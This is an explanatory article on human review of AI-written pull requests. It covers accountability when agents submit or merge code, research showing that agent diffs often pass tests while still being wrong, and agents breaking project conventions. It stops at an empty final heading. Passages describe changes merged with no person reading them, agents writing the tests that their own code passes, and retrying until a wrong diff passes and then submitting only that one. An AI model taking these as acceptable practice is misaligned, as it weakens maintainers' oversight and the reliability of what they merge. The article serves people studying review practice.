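# Human review of AI-authored code: correctness, project conventions and required approval

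## How a code change is checked, reviewed and merged

In code review, someone other than the author reads a change to a program before the change becomes part of it. Most teams do this on a code host such as GitHub or GitLab, which stores a project's files and their history in a repository. Until recently the author was nearly always a person, but a large and growing share of changes now comes from coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and GitHub's Copilot. These are AI systems that read a repository, edit files, run commands and can submit the result for review. The code they produce often works, but teams still have to decide whether to accept it, and they do so with tools and habits they developed for human authors.

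### From request to release

In an invented example, a group of public libraries uses a program to track loans. Librarians can import loans from a spreadsheet, but the import stores each due date as plain text, so the program cannot sort loans by date. A developer asks a coding agent to make the import store real dates.

The agent first creates a branch, a separate line of work that begins as a copy of the main branch. The main branch is the shared version of the code from which the team makes its releases, and the agent's work does not affect it until the two are merged. The agent searches the repository for the code that reads the spreadsheet, edits that file, writes a test and saves the work as a commit, a snapshot with a short description. It then uploads the branch and opens a pull request (called a merge request on GitLab), which is a proposal to merge the branch into the main branch.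 The pull request has its own page on the code host, which mainly shows the diff, the lines that the change adds, removes or alters, and also has space for discussion.

Opening the pull request also starts the automated checks, which run on every pull request. Four kinds are common. A unit test runs one small piece of the program on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected answer; here it might supply a row with the due date 31/12/2026 and check that the result is the last day of December. A type checker reads the code without running it and reports places where the code uses one kind of value but needs another, such as text where a function requires a date. A linter also reads the code without running it, and reports style violations and suspicious patterns, such as an imported library that the code never uses. A security scan looks for known hazards, such as a password written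 into the code, a database query built from text a user typed, or an outside library with a published vulnerability.

If a check fails, the agent can usually read the error output and push a correction, often before any person has looked at the pull request. Reviewers therefore normally see a pull request with all its checks marked green. Those marks are weaker evidence than they look, because a test covers only the cases its author thought of, and in this example the agent wrote the test. A green mark also doesn't always mean that a check ran. GitHub's *About protected branches* explains that a required check can have the status "skipped" and still let the change through.

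The reviewer reads the diff, often with the surrounding files open, and can comment on single lines, ask for changes or approve. An approval is a recorded statement that the pull request may be merged. It applies to the change as the reviewer saw it, so GitHub stores the state of the diff at that moment, and a team can choose to have any later edit cancel the approval. The code host then merges the pull request by adding the branch's commits to the main branch, either when somebody presses a button or automatically once the pull request meets every requirement the team has set. The project's merge-protection rules determine whether approval is one of those requirements.

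The librarians notice nothing until the team builds a new version from the main branch and releases it, which may be weeks later. Some teams release after every merge, so the merge is the last point at which a person can stop a change before it reaches users.

### The two questions a reviewer answers

Suppose the agent's diff looks like this. The lines that start with a plus sign are new, and they replace the line that starts with a minus sign.

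```diff
  imports/loans.py

+ from datetime import datetime
+
+ def to_date(text):
+     return datetime.strptime(text.strip(), "%d/%m/%Y").date()
+
  def read_row(row):
-     return Loan(title=row["title"], due=row["due"])
+     return Loan(title=row["title"], due=to_date(row["due"]))
```

The new function, `to_date`, turns text in the form day/month/year into a date. `read_row`, which handles one row of the spreadsheet, now calls it.

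The code handles 31/12/2026 correctly. A careful reviewer will also consider a row with an empty date cell, which makes the code stop the import with an error. Stopping is correct if every loan must have a due date and the librarians would rather be told about a missing date than have the row imported silently. The diff doesn't show what they want, so the reviewer has to know or ask. In this example the librarians do want the import to stop, so the change is locally correct, meaning that it does the requested task when judged by itself.

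The change does not belong in this project because the agent has written a second date parser. The project already has one, `parse_date` in `common/dates.py`, and every other part of the program calls it. Today the two parsers give the same answer for every date in the spreadsheets, so no user could tell the difference. Next year a library that writes its dates as 2026-12-31 joins the group, and a maintainer (a person with the authority to accept changes and the duty to look after the code later) extends `parse_date` to accept the new form. Searches and reminder emails handle it at once, but the spreadsheet import rejects it, and someone spends an afternoon tracing the failure to the second parser.

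The version that fits the project is shorter:

```diff
  imports/loans.py

+ from common.dates import parse_date
+
  def read_row(row):
-     return Loan(title=row["title"], due=row["due"])
+     return Loan(title=row["title"], due=parse_date(row["due"]))
```

This version is project-consistent, meaning it does the task and follows the conventions and design of the surrounding code. The four automated checks would not ordinarily distinguish the two versions, because both return the right date, have the right types and open no security hole. A linter could catch the first version only if somebody had already written a rule for this project that forbids parsing dates outside `common/dates.py`. The evidence against the first version is in that file, which the agent did not change and the diff therefore does not show.

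Reviewers of agents' pull requests sometimes refer to code that already exists elsewhere in the project. Farrag (2026), in *Reviewing Beyond the Change*, describes a pull request in the repository Arize-ai/phoenix in which an agent had changed documentation about evaluating tables of data. A reviewer replied that "the more common pattern" was to use a different function, which the project already had in a file outside the change. To find out how often this happens, Farrag wrote a program that picks out the names in review comments and looks them up in the repository as it stood before the change. Of 92,042 human comments on agents' pull requests in 2,034 GitHub repositories, 6.5 per cent named something that already existed outside the change.

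That share probably understates how often reviewers draw on their knowledge of the project, because the program misses many references. For example, a comment like "we don't do it this way here" names nothing that the program could look up. Some of the references it does find will be friendly pointers rather than objections. The odds of a comment with such a reference rose by about 35 per cent with each tenfold increase in the number of code files, which is consistent with bigger projects having more for a newcomer to overlook. Farrag also ran the same count on pull requests without signs of AI use in the same repositories and found a similar pattern, with no robust difference between the two groups.

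### Three ways AI-written code arrives

A pull request is AI-authored if a coding agent wrote all or most of its code, no matter who submitted it. The listed submitter may be a person or a piece of software, and this changes who can be held accountable for the code.

In the most familiar arrangement, a developer runs an agent and opens a pull request with its code under their own account. According to Farrag, Claude Code and Codex pull requests reach GitHub this way, as do most of those from Cursor, an AI code editor. Pull requests submitted this way received 53 per cent of the comments in the sample. The submitter is often someone the project already trusts. Work submitted by an owner, member or collaborator of the repository received 43 per cent of the comments on Claude Code's pull requests and 51 per cent of those on Cursor's.

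Responsibility works much as it did before agents. The submitter is the author of record, so a reviewer can fairly expect them to have read the code, to be able to explain it and to fix it if it breaks. But nothing on the page shows whether they have read it. The reviewer may not even know that an agent was involved, because the only outward signs are a branch name that begins with "claude/" or "codex/", or a signature line in the description, and the developer can remove either. If the submitter only skimmed the code, the reviewer is unknowingly the first person to read it properly.

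The second arrangement puts the agent's own name on the pull request. A developer assigns a task, and the agent opens the pull request through a bot account, which is an account that software uses on the code host, with its own permissions. Copilot, Cognition's Devin and Google's Jules all work this way. The reviewer can see that software wrote the code, but the author line no longer names a person who answers for it. Farrag calls the developer behind such a request the delegator, and had to infer who that was from the people assigned to the pull request, those involved in a request for review, and any "Requested by" line. The inference was rough. When Farrag excluded people connected only through a review request, the number of comments attributed to delegators fell by 29 per cent.

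So on a bot's pull request, often neither the delegator nor the approver does everything an author would. The delegator knows what the task was for but may not have read the diff, and the approver may not know the purpose of the code they read. Unless the host or the project forbids it, the delegator can also be the approver, and then appears in the record to be an independent reviewer because the bot is formally the author. In the library example, the developer who asked for the dates to be fixed could then be the only person who looked at the code.

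An agent can also both open a pull request and merge it, using standard GitHub features. A team can give an installed app the right to push to a protected branch, and can have a pull request merge automatically once it meets all requirements. If those requirements are all automated checks, the change can reach the main branch without anyone reading it. If a person has approved the diff, automatic merging only carries out that person's decision. An app with push access still cannot merge while a required check is failing.

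In this arrangement, nobody has judged the individual change, so responsibility moves back to whoever gave the agent permission to merge and decided which checks would be enough. That person approved a whole class of changes, perhaps months earlier, and may never hear of this one. This can be sensible for spelling corrections in the documentation. In the date parser example, however, the duplicate would enter the main branch with every check passed, and no one in the project would know it was there.

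### How much code agents now write

The broadest figures come from GitHub's *Octoverse* (2026), the company's annual count of activity on its platform. EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) reported that more than 40 per cent of the pull requests on GitHub in September 2026 began with an agent's first draft, up from 17 per cent in March. That came to 110 million pull requests, or about 3.7 million a day. For comparison, people and agents together merged an average of 3.5 million pull requests a day on GitHub over the preceding twelve months.

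The 40 per cent is a share of pull requests, classified by who wrote the first draft, not a share of lines of code. Rojas (2026), in *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests*, notes that GitHub treats it as a minimum because it can count only the agents it detects. He also reports that about 87 per cent of the pull requests that agents started changed more than one file, against 79 per cent of the rest, a difference relevant to reviewers. The totals do not measure the quality of the code.

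Outsiders count far fewer agents on GitHub than GitHub does. Amplifying (2026), a small research outfit, examined the 1,990 most recent public pull requests as of 1 December 2026 and found a visible sign of an agent on 17.8 per cent. The sampling error for a random sample of that size is less than two percentage points either way, so most of the gap must come from differences in what GitHub and outsiders count. GitHub's totals generally include private repositories, where companies do much of their work, while outsiders see only the marks that an agent or its user leaves in public. A reviewer looking at a public pull request also sees only those marks.

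The share is higher inside AI companies, though they measure it in code rather than pull requests. Google (2026) reported in April that AI generated 75 per cent of its new code, up from 50 per cent the previous autumn, and that engineers approved it. At Anthropic, Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code entering the production codebase as of May 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Both companies sell coding models and so have a reason to publicise such numbers, and both adopted the tools early. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers produce, on average, eight times as much code per quarter as they did in 2021 to 2025. A team whose output grows that much must find more time for review if it wants a person to read every diff, or else decide which changes can be merged without human review.

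## What passing tests shows about whether code is correct

A team that merges some diffs without human review relies on automated checks, especially tests. A passing test shows that the program gave the expected answer on one input, in one environment. Code is semantically correct only if it does what was intended in every case that matters, including cases no test covers.

Adding tests narrows this gap but cannot close it. The spreadsheet import in the library example accepts any text in the due-date column. Even if every cell held exactly ten characters from an English keyboard, there would be about 6 × 10¹⁹ possible entries, and a machine running a million tests a second would need nearly two million years to try them all. So testers pick a few representative inputs and assume that the code treats similar inputs alike. This assumption is usually fair, but the tests do not check it, so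 code that fails only on 29 February passes every test that uses another date.

Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Patch correctness in automated program repair*, audited 33 studies of how researchers judge machine-written fixes. They argue that passing tests is evidence of correctness only to the extent that the tests cover the relevant behaviour, check for the right results and run properly. Many teams track coverage, the share of lines that the tests execute, but this addresses only part of the problem because a test can execute a line without checking what it produced.

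### How a wrong diff passes

Much of the evidence comes from SWE-bench, a set of tasks built from real bug reports and feature requests in 12 open-source Python projects, and from SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 tasks that software engineers screened for OpenAI in 2024. The agent receives the report or request and the old code, and writes a diff. The benchmark then runs tests that the agent has not seen. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains that some of these tests fail on the old code and should pass once the problem is fixed. Others, called regression tests, pass on the old code and should still pass afterwards.

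In the simplest case, code passes its tests but fails on an input nobody tested. *UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes a task in the plotting library seaborn to make a curve-fitting function handle missing values. The project's test removed x and y values from the same rows. An IBM agent wrote code that dropped missing values from each column separately and raised an error if the columns then had different lengths. The lengths always matched in the test, so the code passed, but it fails on any table that is missing only one x value.

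An agent can also misunderstand the request. Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) give an example in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* The algebra library SymPy wrongly raised an error about imaginary coordinates when creating the point (1, 2) with automatic evaluation off. The agent CodeStory disabled the check for imaginary coordinates in that mode. This removed the error and the test passed, but SymPy would now accept a point that did have an imaginary coordinate. The human developer had fixed the check instead.

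A diff can do what was asked and still break something else. SWE-bench runs only the test files that the original human fix changed, so Wang and colleagues ran all the projects' test files on 877 diffs that had passed. Sixty-eight of them, or 7.8 per cent, failed. A project that runs its whole test suite on every pull request would have caught these failures, but not damage to behaviour the suite never checks.

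Finally, the agent may have written the test itself. This is normal in practice because bug reports rarely come with a test. *Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench* (Ahmed, Ganhotra and colleagues, 2025) used the same model to produce both a diff and a test for each of 449 tasks. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 229 diffs passed the model's own tests, and 50 of those (21.8 per cent) failed the benchmark's hidden tests. With GPT-4o, 176 diffs passed the model's own tests and 58 of those (33.0 per cent) failed the hidden ones. Both models are long superseded, and current ones may well do better.

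Ahmed and colleagues then gave Claude up to 15 rounds to revise its code or its test on the 220 tasks where the two disagreed. The code and test came to agree on 22 tasks, but the code for 14 of those still failed the hidden tests. In one task, the web framework Django was displaying stored data in Python's notation instead of JSON, a standard text format for data. Claude's test checked only the example from the bug report. Claude's revised code handled that example, but when JSON could not represent a value, the code displayed the placeholder for an empty field. The hidden test required it to display the value itself.

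In 18 of the 22 cases the model changed only the code, so outright tampering with tests does not explain most of these results. More likely, the model based both the code and the test on the same reading of the report, so whatever it had overlooked was missing from both.

### Tiktoken: eighteen checks passed, one recovery step missing

*Acquiring and Verifying Repository Norms for Coding Agents* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a case involving both an untested input and a requirement missing from the request. The researchers gave agents 121 tasks in six Python projects and checked the results against functional tests and each project's own practices. One of the projects was Tiktoken, a library that splits text into tokens, the units that language models process.

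Tiktoken's core encoder cannot accept text that contains surrogates, which are codes that the text format UTF-16 uses in pairs to represent characters such as emoji. Surrogates sometimes end up in ordinary text by mistake, singly or in pairs. When the encoder raises an error, the existing `encode` function replaces each complete pair with the character it represents and each unpaired surrogate with a placeholder, then tries again. A comment in the source explains the reason for this repair.

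The task was to add an option for encoding long text in overlapping chunks. DeepSeek V4 Flash wrote a diff that, much simplified, left the function like this:

```python
# existing path
try:
    return core_encode(text)
except UnicodeEncodeError:
    return core_encode(repair(text))

# new path, added by the agent
return [core_encode(chunk) for chunk in split(text)]
```

The diff passed all 18 functional checks but failed a separate check that He and colleagues had written for the recovery step, because the new path calls the encoder directly. Text containing a stray surrogate still encodes as before unless the user switches on chunks, in which case they get an error.

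A reviewer who read the two paths side by side would probably have asked about recovery on the new one, because both use the same encoder with the same weakness. In the agent's defense, the task description told it to keep recovery on the path without chunks, which it did, and did not mention recovery on the new path. Repairing each chunk separately could introduce another error, because a chunk boundary can fall between the two halves of a pair, and one good character would then become two placeholders. Repairing the whole text before splitting it avoids this.

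### The chance that a passing diff is wrong

How much reassurance a pass gives depends on how often the tests let a wrong diff through, and also on how often the agent is wrong in the first place. Let q be the share of diffs that are wrong, b the chance that a wrong diff passes and r the chance that a right one passes. Then

$$P(\text{wrong} \mid \text{pass}) = \frac{qb}{qb + (1-q)r}$$

The numerator is the share of all diffs that are wrong and pass, and the denominator is the share of all diffs that pass. If q = 0.4, b = 0.2 and r = 1, then out of 1,000 diffs, 400 are wrong and 80 of those pass, along with all 600 right ones. The tests help, but about 12 per cent of the 680 passing diffs are still wrong, compared with 40 per cent of all diffs before testing.

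Passing the same test suite is weaker evidence of correctness on harder work. If the agent gets 80 per cent of its diffs wrong, 160 wrong and 200 right ones pass, so 44 per cent of the passing diffs are faulty. If it gets only 10 per cent wrong, about 2 per cent of the passing diffs are faulty. A team that has learned to trust passing tests on routine fixes therefore can't trust them as much on a difficult redesign. Tests that are too strict also make a pass less informative. If they reject a fifth of the right diffs (r = 0.8, with q and b as in the first example), the faulty share of passing diffs rises from 12 to 14 per cent, because fewer right diffs pass.

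The value of b depends on which mistakes the agent makes as well as on the tests, and an agent that revises its code after each failure may end up with mistakes that the tests don't detect. In practice a team knows neither q nor b, but it can estimate the result directly by having people closely examine a random sample of passing diffs.

Repeated attempts make matters worse. Suppose an agent cannot solve a task at all, so every diff it produces is wrong. One attempt fails the tests with probability 1 − b, and k independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − b)^k. The chance that at least one wrong diff passes is therefore

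$$1-(1-b)^k$$

With b = 0.2 this is 20 per cent for one attempt, 67 per cent for five and 89 per cent for ten. If the agent submits only the attempt that passed, its pull request looks the same as one that passed first time. Real attempts are not independent. A model often repeats the same mistake, which slows the rise, but feedback from a failed attempt can speed it up.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured how often solutions to short programming exercises passed the original tests but failed a much larger set. They drew at least 200 solutions per exercise from each of several models. Weaker models' passing solutions failed the larger set more often. Some models could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited tries, because too many of their passing solutions were wrong.

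They also calculated how many attempts are worth making if a wrong solution that passes the tests counts as a loss. Even with free computing, the best number was often below ten. For a weak model, it could be zero if the harm from a hidden bug outweighed the benefit of a right answer. The exercises were small and the models are old, but the reasoning applies to any imperfect test. Wu and colleagues ask that evaluations report how many candidate solutions the system produced and how it chose among them. Reviewers of an agent's pull request could use the same information.

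### What stronger tests found

Several groups have estimated the share of wrong diffs among those that pass by taking accepted diffs from SWE-bench and testing them harder.

Yu and colleagues, in UTBoost, had GPT-4o write extra tests and ran them on both the human fix and the agents' diffs. Two of the researchers examined the cases where a diff behaved differently from the human fix. They found 36 tasks with inadequate tests across SWE-bench Verified and another subset, SWE-bench Lite. They also found faults in the program that reads the test logs. In one Django task, it had recorded the comment "Regression for #9362" as a test name. Correcting the log reader alone exposed 79 wrongly accepted diffs in Verified and 64 in Lite. Adding the new tests brought the total across both subsets to 345.

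Yu then led a second attempt with a different team, *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026). A model first wrote tests for code around the fix that the existing tests did not execute. It then wrote deliberately wrong diffs that still passed, and new tests to reject them. The tests for unexecuted code raised the number of tasks on which some accepted diff failed from 190 to 198, and the tests written to reject the wrong diffs raised it to 251. In one Django task, the original test tried only a text password, and 25 accepted diffs failed when the new test supplied a number.

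Wang and colleagues also compared their 877 diffs with the human fixes. In generated tests, 260 of the diffs behaved differently from the human fixes, and the researchers examined 77 of these by hand. They judged 22 wrong and four right, and could not decide on the other 51. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) summarises an older manual study of diffs from a single agent running on GPT-4.

| Study | Diffs examined | Found wrong although they passed |
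|---|---|---|
| Manual study in *What's in a Benchmark?* | 251 from one agent | 12.75% |
| Wang and colleagues | 877 from three agents | about 11% (estimate from a sample) |
| UTBoost | 584 in Verified, only on 26 weakly tested tasks | 15.7% |
| UTBoost | 599 in Lite, only on 23 weakly tested tasks | 28.4% |
| SWE-ABS | 11,041 from 30 agents | 19.8% |

These percentages measure different things. UTBoost's two figures cover only the tasks on which it found a weakness, so they are not error rates for the whole benchmark. Of the 11,041 diffs that SWE-ABS examined, UTBoost's added tests reject 105, compared with 2,184 for SWE-ABS. Much of the difference between studies therefore comes from how thoroughly the researchers searched for errors.

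Stronger tests can also reject correct code. The SWE-ABS team inspected all 500 tasks and found that on 53 of them the new tests required details specific to the human fix, so a valid alternative could fail. They revised or removed those tests before counting, but the total still depends on the remaining tests being fair. They also classified 100 of the rejected diffs by hand and found that 47 contained faulty logic and 35 were incomplete fixes that missed edge cases.

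The agent ranked first at the end of 2025 scored 78.8 per cent with the original tests and 62.2 per cent with the SWE-ABS tests. If the SWE-ABS tests classify every diff correctly, 37.8 per cent of the agent's diffs were wrong, and the original tests passed 44 per cent of the wrong ones. b is then 0.44, more than twice the value in the worked example.

OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores in February 2026, mainly for two reasons. Its engineers audited 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently and found serious faults in the tests or description of 59.4 per cent of them. In one task, the tests imported a function called `get_annotation` that the description never mentioned, so a correct fix that used another name would fail. OpenAI also found that every leading model it tested could reproduce the human fix or the exact wording of the description for some tasks,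 so models may pass partly from memory.

OpenAI recommended a harder benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, in its place, but withdrew that advice in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, a later audit that estimated that about 30 per cent of Pro's tasks were broken. For 9.4 per cent of tasks, human reviewers most often faulted the tests for checking too little of the requested feature. Harder tasks evidently do not always have better tests. SWE-ABS had already found that its added tests lowered scores by an average of 16.5 percentage points on a sample of 150 Pro tasks, slightly more than on Verified.

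None of these rates applies directly to an ordinary pull request. The benchmarks hide their tests from the agent, whereas an agent working in a real project can read the existing tests and usually writes the new ones, which should make it more common for incorrect code to pass. On the other hand, many projects run their full test suite, and developers give agents many tasks that are easier than the benchmark tasks.

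### Running the new tests on the old code

One simple way to check the tests that the agent wrote is to run them on the code as it stood before the change. A person or a script adds only the new tests to the old code, and they must fail when run. A test that passes there does not detect the problem that the diff is supposed to fix. Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) call this check a "reverse-classical" test in *Introducing FrontierCode* and use it in a benchmark that Cognition, Devin's maker, built with open-source maintainers.

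In the library example, a new test that calls `to_date` fails on the old code because the function does not exist there, and it would fail even if it checked nothing. A person should therefore read the error message to confirm that the test failed because of a wrong result rather than a missing name. The check also does not suit changes meant to preserve behaviour, such as refactoring, because good tests for those pass both before and after the change.

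Even a test that fails for the right reason may cover only one example. In the experiment by Ahmed and colleagues, the revision loop stopped only when the test failed on the old code and passed on the new, yet 14 of the 22 diffs that met this condition were wrong. Wu and colleagues report a larger comparison on SWEPatchTest, a benchmark with 619 tasks and more than 82,000 candidate diffs. In the best configuration, the generated tests failed on the old code and passed on the human fix for 59 per cent of tasks, but they also classified every sampled diff correctly as right or wrong for only 9 per cent. Classifying every diff correctly is a strict standard, and it gets stricter as the number of candidates grows, but the drop still shows that checking a test against the old code establishes little by itself.

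### Looking for the same bug elsewhere

Another check is to look for the same fault in code that does a similar job. A bug report typically describes where a user encountered the problem. If the PDF export mishandles accented names, for instance, the Excel export may contain a copy of the same code. An agent that fixes only the PDF export can resolve the reported problem and pass its test while leaving the same fault in the Excel export.

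The second version of the benchmark, described in Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), grades this as "thoroughness". The criteria cover correctness conditions that the request does not state but that an agent can be expected to infer from the request and the existing code, such as fixing a bug in every path that shares it. The missing recovery step in Tiktoken is a similar omission, although in that case only the new path was faulty.

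Human developers miss subtle edge cases too. Cognition often found such misses when it audited the solutions it had taken from merged pull requests, and in 80 per cent of tasks the benchmark's reference solution now differs from the merged code. In one case an agent found a security vulnerability in the merged code, which Cognition reported to the maintainers.

Finding similar code does not show whether the similarity is a fault. Two exports may treat names differently because their customers asked for different things, and an agent that makes them uniform introduces a bug. Wider fixes also produce larger diffs, which take longer to review and may change code the requester wanted left alone. If the agent is unsure, it may do better to list the similar places in the pull request and let a maintainer decide.

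### What formal proof adds

A formal proof can cover every input. The developer, or an agent, writes a specification, which is a precise statement of what the program must do, and then a proof that the code satisfies it. A program called a proof checker verifies each step. Stroebl and colleagues contrast this with unit tests because a proof checker does not accept wrong proofs. In the formula, b becomes zero, so a proof that passes is valid even if an agent tried ten thousand proofs to find it.

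That guarantee covers only what the specification states. If the specification for a sorting function requires only that the output be in ascending order, a function that always returns an empty list satisfies it. The specification must also require the output to contain exactly the items that went in, and a proof checker cannot detect that this clause is missing. For the spreadsheet import, someone could prove that the code correctly imports every real date in day/month/year form, including 29 February. The theorem would not cover empty cells, because only the librarians can decide what should happen to them.

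A person still has to read the specification and compare it with what the users want. An agent can draft the specification, but if the agent misunderstood the request, both the specification and the code may contain the same mistake, and the proof will still succeed. Wu and colleagues make a related point about studies that judge fixes against contracts, which are written specifications for individual functions. Contracts are a firmer standard than most repository tasks offer, but they can also contain errors.

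Reading a specification can be much less work than reading the code. The requirement for a sorting function, for example, fits in two sentences, however complicated the algorithm. But much everyday software has no such short description. A complete specification of a web form, with its layout, error messages and special cases, might be about as long as the code, so reading it instead would save the reviewer little work.

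## Project conventions and why working code can break them

The duplicate date parser in the library example returns the right date for every cell, so it would pass even formal verification. But it breaks a project convention, which is a written or unwritten rule about how a project's contributors code, test, document or submit their changes. Agents follow such rules much less reliably than they produce working code.

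### How a team can check each kind of convention

Some conventions need no human attention because a tool enforces them. Django requires contributors' code to pass black, which formats Python in one fixed style, and isort, which sorts imports. A uniform layout keeps diffs small. If an agent re-wraps a whole file while fixing a bug, the reviewer has to find three real changes among two hundred changed lines, and the project's history will show that commit as the last change to every one of those lines. This is easy to prevent, because the formatter can usually rewrite the code before review.

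Other written rules have no ready-made tool to check them, but someone can write a script that does. SymPy limits the first line of a commit message to 71 characters, and the rules of the astronomy library astropy call for a short description in the code of every public function. Such rules mostly help people who read the project later. Breaking one causes no immediate problem, but a maintainer who later searches the history for the reason behind a line may find only "fix bug". The script sometimes needs more than the finished files. It needs both versions of the code to check that a new test fails on the old one, and a record of the agent's commands to check that the agent ran the tests before committing.

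Many conventions exist only as patterns in the code. For example, the library project sends every date through `parse_date`. Such a pattern lets a maintainer change the program's behaviour in one place, but code that doesn't follow it misses the change. A search can find the pattern, but somebody has to decide whether it is a rule or a coincidence.

Some decisions need a maintainer's judgement. For example, whether to extend or replace a public function depends on who uses it and on the project's future plans, which the code doesn't show. Mistakes in these decisions can be the hardest to correct, because other people's programs come to depend on a public interface and the project may have to support it for years.

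A team can move a convention to a cheaper kind of check, as it would by writing a linter rule for `parse_date`.

### Three changes that worked and still broke a rule

Jinja is a Python library that fills templates with data, for instance to produce web pages. He and colleagues, who reported the Tiktoken case, asked Qwen 3.5 Flash to add a `case_sensitive` option to `groupby`, a filter that sorts items into groups. The agent changed both the ordinary and asynchronous versions of the filter, added tests for each, and updated the description in the code. The diff passed all 171 functional checks. But Jinja's contribution guide also requires an entry in `CHANGES.rst`, the project's list of changes for each release. The task description didn't mention this, and the agent did not write an entry.

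The changelog entry matters for this change because the option is off by default in released versions of Jinja, so a template that used to list "Oslo" and "oslo" as two groups now lists one. Users who notice the difference after an upgrade will look for the reason in the changelog. Adding the entry during review takes a minute, but at release time somebody would have to work out from the commits that users needed to know.

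Django's guide requires tests to use `assertIs(x, True)` instead of `assertTrue(x)`. `assertTrue(x)` accepts any value that Python treats as true in a condition, including the number 1 and any non-empty text, while `assertIs(x, True)` accepts only `True` itself. The stricter check catches a function that should return `True` but returns, say, the text "no". *Correct Code, Broken Contributions?* (Dang, Goh and colleagues, 2026) shows an agent's diff that passed the full test suite but broke this rule by using `self.assertTrue(all(...))`.

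In that line the two methods are equivalent, because Python's `all` can only return `True` or `False`, so the violation hid no bug. The reason to correct it is that contributors copy the tests they find, and the next function they test may return other values. It is also quicker for a reviewer to apply the rule everywhere than to work out whether each exception is safe.

The third case comes from FrontierCode, the benchmark that Lu and colleagues built with open-source maintainers. The project is a C++ tool for JSON schemas, which are descriptions of how data must be structured. The task was to write a function, `LOG_WARNING()`, that adds the prefix "warning:" and sends the message to standard error, the usual channel for error messages, and then to use it for every warning in the program. Some warnings run over several lines. With the text shortened, the maintainer's version and the one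 that Claude Opus 4.8 consistently wrote look like this:

```cpp
// what the maintainer requires
LOG_WARNING() << "first line\n"
              << "second line\n";

// what the model wrote
LOG_WARNING() << "first line\n";
std::cerr     << "second line\n";
```

`std::cerr` is standard error, so both versions print the same thing today, and no test of the current output can distinguish them. But if the project later changes `LOG_WARNING()` to write to a file, the model's version will send only the first line of each long warning to the file, and the rest will still appear on the screen. A script could search for this pattern once somebody had thought of it, but a maintainer had to see that it would matter. Under the benchmark, it is a reason not to merge.

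### How often agents break written rules

These cases show how a working change can break a convention, but not how often this happens. Dang and colleagues measured the frequency in October 2026 with SWE-CC, a benchmark based on the contributor documentation of the 12 projects in SWE-bench Verified. Claude Opus 5 read the documentation and split it into 1,759 individual rules, each with a condition and a required behaviour. The researchers kept the 823 that were mandatory, concerned the contributor's own work and left evidence that a program could inspect. They dropped any rule whose violation they could describe only with a word like "appropriate".

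Claude then turned each rule into a checker, a short program with two parts. One part finds everything the rule applies to, such as every commit the agent made, and the other judges each item. For SymPy's limit on the length of commit messages, the checker counts characters. Django's rule that the first line of a commit message use the past tense is harder to check, so the checker looks for a leading verb that ends in "-ed" or is on a list of 118 irregular forms such as "made". If a rule applies to nothing in the agent's work, it counts neither for nor against the agent. The researchers tested the checkers on invented examples, normally one that obeyed the rule, one that broke it and one to which it did not apply. Two software engineers then independently reviewed 150 checkers and on average accepted an estimated 87 per cent as correct. Most of the remaining faults were in checkers that applied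 a rule too widely.

The tasks were the 500 bug fixes and small features in SWE-bench Verified, and the agent also had to commit each change and write a pull request description. Four models each ran in two agent programs, mini-SWE-agent and OpenHands. Each combination attempted every task in two settings, for 8,000 runs in all. In one setting, the agent received the web address of the documentation and an instruction to consult it first, and in the other it received a local file listing the rules.

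Agents that had only the address broke 43.1 per cent of the applicable rules, although their code passed the benchmark's tests in about 83 per cent of runs. Supplying the rules raised compliance by almost nine percentage points and barely changed the share of runs that passed the tests. Even the best combination, DeepSeek V4 Flash in OpenHands with the rules supplied, broke 29 per cent of the applicable rules. In runs whose code passed, half of the violations concerned how the agent had worked, such as committing without running the test suite, and a reviewer could not have seen them in the diff.

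The results vary widely by kind of rule, which the averages don't show. Each range in the table gives the lower and higher results of the two agent programs.

| Kind of rule | Number of rules | Followed, address only | Followed, rules supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language and framework style | 163 | 84.0–84.2% | 85.1–85.9% |
| Special procedures, such as retiring an old function | 107 | 70.9–72.8% | 69.3–74.2% |
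| Tests and test style | 160 | 67.4–71.0% | 71.4–74.6% |
| Documentation | 224 | 62.2–62.7% | 61.1–62.6% |
| Commits | 40 | 59.9–63.4% | 87.0–90.1% |
| General code quality | 35 | 41.1–41.5% | 54.4–56.1% |
| Pull request and release details | 57 | 36.4–39.6% | 51.6–58.9% |
| AI-assisted contributions | 37 | 15.3–20.6% | 26.6–30.7% |

Models follow a language's usual style well without help, probably because their training data contains so much code written that way. But they can't infer a project's commit rules, such as that Django requires a ticket number in the commit message and the web framework Flask forbids one. Models usually follow such rules when given them.

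The very low figure for rules on AI-assisted contributions is partly a result of the experiment's design. Agents often left out statements that projects require about the use of AI. But 18 of the 823 checkers concern a human contributor, and most of those 18 are in this group. One example is a rule that a person must certify that they have read and understood the change, which an agent working alone cannot truthfully do.

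Much of the trouble was that agents never read the rules. Given only the address, they tried to open the documentation in 29 per cent of runs and obtained text from it in 13 per cent. Given the local file, they opened it in 92 per cent of runs but gained only nine points. This suggests that finding the rules is the smaller part of the problem, though the gain varied widely between models. In mini-SWE-agent, GPT-5.6 Luna always opened the file and gained 15.8 points, while Kimi K2.5 opened it in 43 per cent of runs and gained one point.

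SWE-CC has several limits. Of its 823 checkers, 529 are approximate, such as the one for the past tense. This seems to be a fairly small problem, since that checker matched a human reader's judgement on 99.6 per cent of 3,661 commits, and counting only the 294 exact checkers changes no model's compliance by more than 4.7 points. A bigger limit is that 304 rules never applied in any run, mostly because they govern work that fixing a bug doesn't involve. The models (GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.7 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Kimi K2.5) were mostly their makers' smaller ones, and larger models may comply more often.

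### Finding the rules nobody wrote down

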